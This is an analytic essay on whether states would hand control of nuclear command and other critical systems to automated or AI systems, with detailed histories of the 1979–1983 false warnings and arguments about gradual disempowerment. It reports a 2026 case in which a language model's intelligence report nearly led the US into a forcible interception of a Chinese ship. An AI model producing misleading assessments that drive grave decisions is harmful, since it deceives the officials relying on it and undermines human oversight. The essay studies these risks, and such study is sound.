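# Whether governments would hand control of critical systems to autonomous machines, and when trust in state control proves misplaced

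## What it means to hand control to a machine

Governments have run parts of their most dangerous equipment automatically since the Cold War. Computers sort signals from satellites that watch for missile launches, and air-defence batteries can track an aircraft and fire on it with very little human help. Welfare agencies have also let software decide which citizens owe money to the state. Many of these systems contain no artificial intelligence in the current sense and follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, of the form "if the sensor reads this, do that". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that such rules work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones. Newer systems derive their own rules from large amounts of data and can do far more, but Herbert Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that people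 generally cannot work out why a given input produced a given output.

This history raises the questions of whether a government would hand a machine control over something as grave as nuclear retaliation, and when it is a mistake to believe a government that says its officials remain in charge. Both answers depend on what counts as control. Handing over control means letting a machine's output take effect unless a person steps in, whether or not anyone formally decided to allow it. A minister can do this by signing an order that switches a system to automatic, and an overworked office can do much the same by no longer checking what the system produces.

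### Formal and effective control

A person has *formal control* of a machine when they have the authority to approve or stop what it does. *Effective control* also requires the time, information, skill and standing to decide differently from the machine.

Suppose a lieutenant sits at an air-defence console. The software marks an approaching aircraft as hostile and recommends firing, and no missile launches until she presses a key. Formally, she has complete control. But she has only eight seconds to decide, which is too short to radio anyone, and everything on her screen comes from the software that made the recommendation. She has never known the system to be wrong, and if she refuses and the aircraft attacks, she will have to explain the deaths. So she presses the key, as she would have done for almost any aircraft the software marked. Under the same rules, she would have effective control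 if she had a separate radar, four minutes to decide, some practice with the software's known mistakes and a commander who would back a refusal.

The lieutenant is a *human in the loop*, meaning that the system cannot act until a person selects or authorises the action. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An engineer could move her from the first role to the second by changing what her key does, so that the missile launches after eight seconds unless she presses it. Her software began as a *decision-support system*, which gathers or ranks information or makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person. After the change, it would be part of an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The change would matter a great deal to lawyers, though it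 probably wouldn't alter what happens to the aircraft.

Lin imagines a warning system that takes data from satellites and radars and gives a national leader a confident recommendation, with no people involved in between. This would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no way to judge the recommendation except by relying on the system that produced it.

How people use a machine's advice also depends on how much they trust it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the same person can show both. They may be slow to trust a new machine but, once convinced that it works, be willing to give up their own judgement even when there is evidence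 that the machine is wrong. Operators who rely on automation for years may also lose the skills they would need to take over from it.

### Why states delegate

Speed is the most obvious reason to hand control to a machine. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before the American drones overhead could find them. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence analyst Peter W. Singer cites a military study that called this a "90-second war". The volume of data is another reason. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of that war, and with their Israeli allies they were tracking hundreds of thousands of moving parts, more than any staff could follow by hand. According to the defence site War on the Rocks, General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command,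 which runs the American nuclear forces, said AI could automate data collection, streamline processing and speed up sharing with allies.

Governments also turn to machines to save money, though this motive gets less attention. Singer observes that armed forces adopt AI to save money, time or staff, as any large institution does, and that most military uses are in support work such as medicine and logistics, which accounts for over 90% of military jobs. A benefits agency with a backlog of cases is under the same pressure, though it faces no enemy.

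A government may automate less for efficiency than because it fears a decapitation strike, an attack that kills its leaders before they can order a response. Automation can keep transmitting orders after the people who gave them are dead. The United States began using such a system in 1968. A person had to start it, but it could then keep sending orders to the forces even if an attack destroyed the command centres.

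A government may also distrust its own officers. Chris McGuire, who worked on Russian nuclear arms control at the US State Department, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026) that Russia automated part of its nuclear command because its leaders did not trust their people to use the weapons when told to. Horowitz and colleagues add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could run them. In such cases the ruler automates a task to take it away from people, and may well see this as gaining control.

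### How a nuclear warning reaches a head of state

Nuclear command, control and communications, or *NC3*, is the set of sensors, computers, links and procedures that a state uses to warn its nuclear forces and give them orders. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a much larger number of ordinary military networks feed into them or could.

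In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, describe how the United States would detect and respond to a missile attack. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of the launch, and long-range radars then look for the missile itself. Planners call this check *dual phenomenology*. Two instruments that work on different physical principles must agree, so that a fault in one isn't mistaken for an attack. The president then discusses a response by phone with the secretary of defense and the commander of Strategic Command, probably while on the way to a bunker or an aircraft. The president alone decides, and neither the advisers nor Congress can overrule the order, which travels down a chain of command to the crews who launch the weapons. Lin notes that no country's leader is known to have a button that ignites the missiles'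 engines directly.

Singer puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Lowther and McGiffin quote an estimate that the president has under ten minutes of that to absorb the information, review the options and choose. They add that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises, so the person who must decide has never practised. Newer hypersonic glide vehicles cut the window to under ten minutes, by Singer's figures, because they manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them, though they fly little faster than older missiles.

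*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a government that waits for the first explosion may lose them. But if the sensors are wrong and no attack is under way, the launch itself starts the war. Submarines are hard to find and would likely survive a first strike, so a country that relied on them would have less need to hurry. Lin observes that giving up silo-based missiles would therefore reduce the risk from false warnings. When launch on warning is not involved, Shanahan writes, leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate.

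States also differ over which mistake they fear. American officials worry most about false alarms. Chinese officials, according to Horowitz and colleagues, have less faith in their early-warning systems and worry more about missing a real attack. Faster computers look attractive to both because they give leaders more time to think, but the faster process also removes steps at which someone might have noticed an error.

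### Would governments hand it over?

Singer argues that political leaders would refuse to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. No president would let a machine pick a Supreme Court justice, he says, and a nuclear launch matters far more. He also argues that elected leaders would wreck their careers by even planning such a transfer, when 3% of Americans think one should trust information from AI almost all of the time. In his view, authoritarian rulers guard their power even more closely. In China the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Singer thinks the armed forces have little need for such a system anyway, because nuclear targets are large and mostly chosen in advance.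 He adds that an enemy could feed the machine false data, and that there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. Laws and pledges also oppose the idea, but laws can change, and he puts more weight on the politics.

Two former American officials reach a similar view for different reasons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, says in the ChinaTalk conversation that a government could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI, and that the American system left the decision with the president because using nuclear weapons is a political decision. McGuire says that leaving the choice with the president means a few very stressful minutes, while taking it away adds a large risk for a small gain. He limits this claim to the first use of nuclear weapons. Once they have been launched, he expects people to delegate a great deal, possibly including further nuclear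 strikes. Singer still believes that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the loss of time to think.

Others expect some governments to delegate on purpose, when they feel threatened or outpaced. Horowitz and colleagues start from the *second strike*, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that is sure of its second strike gains little from automation and takes on a new risk of accidents, but one that has doubts must weigh that risk against the risk of a disarming attack. It may then accept automated warning, automated target selection or even a more automated launch posture. The usual precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had died. A government might also want its enemies to know that it no longer controlled retaliation, like a driver in a game of chicken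 who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Horowitz and colleagues argue that this would be hard to prove to an enemy because automation is software.

Lowther and McGiffin recommend that the United States deliberately delegate control. They first argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019) that the country "may need to develop something that might seem unfathomable", an automated response system based on AI. In the 2024 version, a new president works with advisers in peacetime to choose a response to each of a range of possible attacks, and staff enter those choices into the system. In manual mode, the system processes warnings faster and, during an attack, shows the president the earlier choice that fits best. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis after telling the adversary, it detects the attack, matches it to the nearest stored choice and authorises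 the response. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they disagreed.

Lowther and McGiffin argue that this does not give the decision to AI, since the president has already made it. Lin writes that "no serious proposal" would entrust the launch decision to a computer. Both statements may hold if a choice made months earlier counts as the decision. But in automatic mode, the machine's reading of the sensors takes effect unless someone intervenes, which is what handing over control means. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz lay out the case of critics, who object that warning systems have raised false alarms before and that there is no large body of data on nuclear war to train a better one.

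Newer versions of this second answer emphasize rivalry more. In Boulanin's edited volume for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), some contributors feared that nuclear states would lower their safety standards to keep a technological edge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage the automation of nuclear decisions. They acknowledge recent assurances to the contrary from several nations, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. They think the temptation to automate may be strongest for weaker states that are losing ground.

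According to the third answer, control will pass to machines gradually, through advice, filtering and speed, without anyone deciding that it should. Shanahan took this view in his *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, given in Washington in September 2026. He said that AI's effect on the information environment around a decision may be a greater danger than letting AI launch the weapons itself. That environment includes what commanders take to be true, how quickly they have to decide, and what software is already doing on their behalf. His 2025 article describes how an assessment from an intelligence sensor or a language model outside the nuclear system goes into a broader assessment, and then into the president's briefing. An error can grow along the way, and the president may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative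 AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that, in the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. According to Biddle, the model almost misled the country into a war with China while under direct human supervision.

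Each step along this route can look like an improvement, and some may be. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to decide might weigh the alternatives, and the civilian deaths each would cause, more carefully with a machine's help. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that AI will give commanders under pressure a list of responses that omits the more creative ones. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their existing blind spots. Commanders who keep formal control may also slowly lose some of the skill that makes it effective. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that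 command intuition grows through practice, and that officers who get used to deferring to a machine have fewer occasions to develop it.

The most general form of the argument concerns whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. As machines become better substitutes, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist eventually lose their place to those who do not. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that lets its systems act freely. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their labour. This can happen without any machine seeking power or any government choosing it. *Why do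 we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms on which such gradual scenarios rely.

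## False warnings of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Computers took over much of the work of nuclear warning in the 1960s and 1970s. They could not launch anything, but they supplied most of what an officer knew in the first minutes of an alarm. In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, officers were in roughly the position of the lieutenant at the air-defence console, with a screen that showed an attack and little time to question it. The two American cases, in 1979 and 1980, are well documented because the secretary of defense explained them to the president in secret memos soon afterwards. The account of the Soviet case, in 1983, comes mainly from what the duty officer remembered years later.

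### How American officers sorted alarms

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, had its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers turned sensor data into warnings and sent them to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland.

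Two senators investigated the system after the 1980 alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the infrared satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor, including the northern radars that would track missiles coming from Soviet territory, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts depended on NORAD's computers for that data.

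When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If they could not rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a missile attack conference, which would include the president, and nobody had ever called one. At the lowest level, Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference.

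### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. The fullest early account is a memo to President Jimmy Carter from Harold Brown, the secretary of defense. It is included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, an army colonel who was military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown explained that a simulated attack used to test the system had entered the live warning display. The computers then automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they were designed to do.

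The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. It was convincing because operators at several command posts simultaneously saw the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, and NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and Brown wrote that it had "clearly, correctly and conclusively" judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. A later release by the National Security Archive,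 a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. In that version, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes after they appeared NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

Accounts also differ about which forces moved. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing much closer to the event, though he was also accountable for the system. The later account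 may include details from June 1980, when bomber crews certainly did go to their aircraft.

According to the National Security Archive, the simulation was running in a software test and moved into the live display for reasons that nobody fully explained. The Archive says newspapers distorted this by reporting that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called Brown's memo "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball". Carter replied to Brown that this was "a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately". Aaron's note and Carter's reply appear in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of documents from the period.

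NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request had failed for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a test site outside the mountain. The site cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had ruled out a recurrence. Within four months, test data twice entered the warning system as real data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator at a satellite station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Neither error involved the test computer connection that Brown's rules covered. Staff recognised both errors at once, and in the second case they had given every user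 72 hours' notice of the test.

### Who was telephoned, and when

The best-known story from these years comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA and the Pentagon. According to Gates, as quoted by the National Security Archive, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

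Gates dates this 3 a.m. alarm to November 1979 and attributes it to exercise tapes. UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), says it began at 8:50 a.m., and the first press report, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), cites officials who thought the alert was too doubtful to notify top leaders.

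The details fit June 1980 better, except for the tapes, which were part of the November 1979 alarm. The alarm on 3 June began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and SAC's screens showed first 200 missiles and then 2,020, which together come close to Gates's second figure. According to the National Security Archive, Odom wrote after that alarm that he had listened to the conference call the night before and found it "eerie".

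A third alarm may have added to the confusion. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had called him at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes him wondering how to spend the four or five minutes he thought were left.

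The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that, according to reports, neither the president nor the secretary of defense had heard about it at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign, and Washington's reply called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Brezhnev was right about Carter, at least, as the president's note to Brown shows. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram on what to tell the NATO allies, stressed that the system allowed human judgement to override a malfunction. But Marshall Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

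### A failed chip in 1980

The second set of alarms began on 28 May 1980, when false missiles appeared for six seconds. The serious alarm came six days later. The times below come from Hart and Goldwater's report and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo that Brown sent Carter on 7 June.

| Time after the first false display, 3 June 1980 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes (2:26 a.m.) | SAC's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines |
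| 18 seconds | The number rises, and soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines; NORAD tells SAC that it sees nothing |
| A little later | SAC's screen clears; crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen begins to show 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200; its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
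| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off before the Pentagon's watch officer stopped it, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded and Carter read. Its counterpart in the Pacific did take off. The officers already had good reason to doubt the screens, because no sensor had detected a launch, the missile numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the screens at the Pentagon and SAC showed different attacks. Even so, *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980), records that the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles.

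The fault was in the equipment that carried the warnings. NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages to confirm that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the display at one post might show 200 missiles and another 2,020. NORAD's own screen got its data by a different route and showed no missiles. Its staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other posts.

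Engineers then installed software to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the software did not stop it. SAC's screens showed some 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time the president's command aircraft stayed where it was. NORAD immediately told the other posts that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes. In July, Brown reported that the suspect chip would not fail again under test, a sentence Carter marked with an exclamation mark.

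To address the fault, NORAD began checking its lines with ordinary test messages, added a screen that showed what it was transmitting, and had its computers compare each outgoing message with the original data. The command posts also kept a voice line open at all times.

Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to send the crews to their aircraft on *any* indication of an attack. SAC had therefore already handed control of that first step to the warning system, because the officer had to act on what his screen showed, without judging it. His new orders required him, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data sent directly by the sensors. The details of some new procedures are still secret. The government withheld the passage describing them when it released the Department of Defense's 1980 progress report, *False Missile Alerts*, in January 2025.

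Odom wanted to go further. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he asked for an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review their own failures. He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a heavy attack, so that a president could choose when to respond, instead of having to do so "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He compared the existing war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun.

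### Stanislav Petrov and the Oko satellites

The Soviet Union put its own warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), on duty in the early 1980s. They watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the flame of a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the control centre south of Moscow when a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch".

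Petrov later described the night to David Hoffman of the Washington Post and to the BBC. The computer reported one missile from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest grade of reliability. Specialists who separately monitored the satellites told him they had registered no missiles, but the rules required him to go by the computer. He telephoned the duty officer at headquarters and reported a malfunction. Ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose over the horizon, so Petrov had to wait. By his account, 23 minutes passed before he knew that nothing had happened.

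Petrov gave several reasons for his choice: he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. He still put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators later traced it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds when the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up. Engineers revised the system and later added satellites in a different orbit as a cross-check. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. The published accounts describe no movement of Soviet nuclear forces.

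It is less certain that Petrov's doubts alone prevented a Soviet nuclear launch than popular accounts such as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) suggest. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His report went to the headquarters of the warning system, and from there a warning would have gone to the General Staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, argues that these officials would have waited for other evidence rather than launch on satellite data alone. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear command, thought the danger was much greater, because leaders who heard that missiles were coming would have had only minutes to choose.

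The timing supports Blair's worry. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The World also describes an American intelligence review, released in 2015, which concluded that Soviet leaders in 1983 believed the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, and that Washington may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". Petrov seems to have stopped the alarm at the first point where a person could. We don't know whether someone above him would have done the same.

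### Why one alarm proves so little

A nuclear warning is more likely to come from a fault than from an attack, because real attacks are so much rarer than faults. An officer who distrusts one therefore has a sound reason, even if he seems to be relying on nerve or instinct.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given occasion is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but a sensor this accurate would be very good. In ten million such occasions, there would be about 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other 9,999,900 occasions. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so when the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is about 1%.

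An alarm is much more likely to be real if a second sensor confirms it, provided that the sensors are independent, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated. The second sensor confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks but repeats only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. Of the resulting 108 double alarms, 98 are real, or about 91%. Calculating with odds gives the same result. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. The odds begin at 1 to 99,999, rise to about 1 to 101 after the first alarm, and reach nearly 10 to 1 after the second.

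This is why the United States checks satellites against radar, a practice called dual phenomenology. A cloud that reflects sunlight may trigger a false warning from an infrared satellite but will not produce a radar track. If the second sensor is working and detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 1% to about 1 in 10,000. In effect, the American officers made this second calculation in 1979 and 1980, when they saw that the satellites and radars were working and had detected nothing.

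Everything depends on the word "independent". Suppose the second "sensor" is only another screen fed by the same computer. Whenever the computer sends a false alarm to the first screen, it sends one to the second as well, so the second adds no information and the chance of an attack stays at 1%. Ten more screens would not help. Partial dependence also does a surprising amount of damage:

| If the first alarm is false, how often does the second repeat it? | Chance of attack after both alarms |
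|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | 91% |
| 1 time in 100 | 50% |
| 1 time in 10 | 9% |
| Always (same computer) | 1% |

On 9 November 1979, one computer sent the same test scenario to several command posts, where the matching displays must have seemed like strong confirmation of an attack. In June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon both received false missile warnings from the same chip. By luck, the chip garbled each message differently, and the mismatch exposed the fault. If it had reported 200 missiles to every post, the warning would have been harder to dismiss. In 1983, one satellite reported all five missiles in Petrov's warning from one angle, so they were not five separate pieces of evidence. The computer's high reliability rating drew on the same data.

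The result also depends on the starting estimate of the chance of an attack, which changes with politics. In a severe crisis, leaders might put that chance at 1 in 100. A single alarm from the same sensor would then raise it to 91%, as high as two independent alarms would raise it in quiet times, and a president would have far less reason to wait for a second alarm. This is perhaps the most worrying feature of the calculation, because a crisis is also when officers are most tired, forces are moving, and the enemy's intentions are most likely to be misjudged.

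Making sensors less sensitive helps only up to a point. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, a single alarm would still mean only a 9% chance of attack, and a sensor adjusted to filter out more harmless signals may also miss a real missile. Hart and Goldwater call this balance a continuing problem.

### Did the safeguards work?

In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the alarm was on the whole reassuring, because the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. After the June alarms, Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead, but that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. He reasoned that people stood between the computers and any such action. A crew can start a bomber's engines to protect it from destruction on the ground, then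 switch them off if the alarm proves false.

That memo was background for answering questions about the alarms. Brown had sounded more anxious a week earlier, on 7 June, when he told the president that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He still trusted the human safeguards. He also recommended fixing the system with "a minimum of publicity", because the Soviets might lose confidence in it too.

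Hart and Goldwater largely shared his confidence. They concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had caught the electronic system's errors. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements could be true, since forces can react too early without coming near a launch.

Brown's view has support from scholars, many of them at Berkeley, who studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among other operations. In their work, known as high-reliability theory, they argue that an organisation can be much safer than any of its parts. This requires leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as machines, constant training, junior staff who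 are allowed to act on what they see, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

In the American alarms, officers compared sources within a minute or two, telephoned one another and rejected warnings on their screens that the sensors did not support. They also learned to react with more restraint. Fighters took off in November 1979 but stayed on the ground in June 1980, and over successive alarms the president's command aircraft went from flying to taxiing to not moving. According to Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, warning failures continued after 1980 but did not set off further alerts.

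The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he identified two features that make a system prone to disaster. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot observe. The other is tight coupling, in which one step follows another so quickly that there is no time to recover. Perrow argued that in a system with both features, some small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however careful the staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

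GAO counted 84 NORAD computers, which ran more than ten million software instructions. Their warnings gave people only minutes to act.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, and so new ways for a system to fail. His example was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

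Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, which he chose as a hard case for Perrow because their safety record was apparently excellent. His findings in the archives moved him towards the pessimists. One of his examples is the B-52 bomber that used to circle the warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base or only its communications had failed. In January 1968, a B-52 on that mission crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar, or a bomb had detonated fully, the flight meant to help rule out a false alarm would have produced false evidence of an attack.

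The 1979 and 1980 alarms include several smaller cases of the same kind. The November 1979 alarm grew out of testing. In June 1980, the false numbers travelled in messages meant to check that the warning lines worked, and the second alarm that month came while engineers were looking for the cause of the first. The oddest case came on 3 June. By Hart and Goldwater's account, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically led Pacific Command to prepare its command aircraft, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

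Sagan also doubted that the military had learned enough. He thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than discuss the system's design and the people responsible for it. Repeated mistakes with test data give his view some support. He found that on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because operators were running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. The same kind of mistake happened again in 1979 and twice in March 1980.

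His most important objection is that, by luck, the false attacks of November 1979 and June 1980 appeared when the sensors were detecting no real launch and Washington was in no acute crisis with Moscow. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet navy fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in an exercise, and the path of one of them briefly appeared to threaten the United States. If that launch had coincided with the chip failure eleven weeks later, officers would have had a genuine detection alongside the false numbers, and perhaps much more trouble telling them apart.

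Brown's "no chance" is therefore much stronger than his evidence. Four alarms reached a threat assessment conference in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, and all four ended safely. But even if the safeguards failed disastrously in one such alarm out of ten, there would be about a two-in-three chance that four would end safely. The 147 lesser conferences add some reassurance, though most probably tested the safeguards less severely. The record does support the narrower claim that American officers could catch this sort of error when they had working sensors that reported to them separately, a few minutes to compare the readings, and no strong reason to expect war. Petrov had fewer of these conditions for effective control.

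Brown worried that officers who had seen many false alarms might make the opposite mistake and ignore a real one. The command posts had fallen into some confusion in June while they looked for the source of the bad data, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack that began with similarly bad data. They suspected that checklists could not cover every such case.

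American safeguards also could not protect against a Soviet mistake. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect American crews preparing for war, put their own forces on alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official, quoted by the National Security Archive, would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

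## The Soviet Perimeter system for nuclear retaliation

By the time of Petrov's false alarm in 1983, Soviet engineers were also working on how to respond to a real attack that had killed everyone with the authority to order a response. Their solution was a partly automatic launch system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. According to Lowther and McGiffin, no other country has tried to automate the command of its nuclear weapons in this way.

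### Fear of losing the leadership

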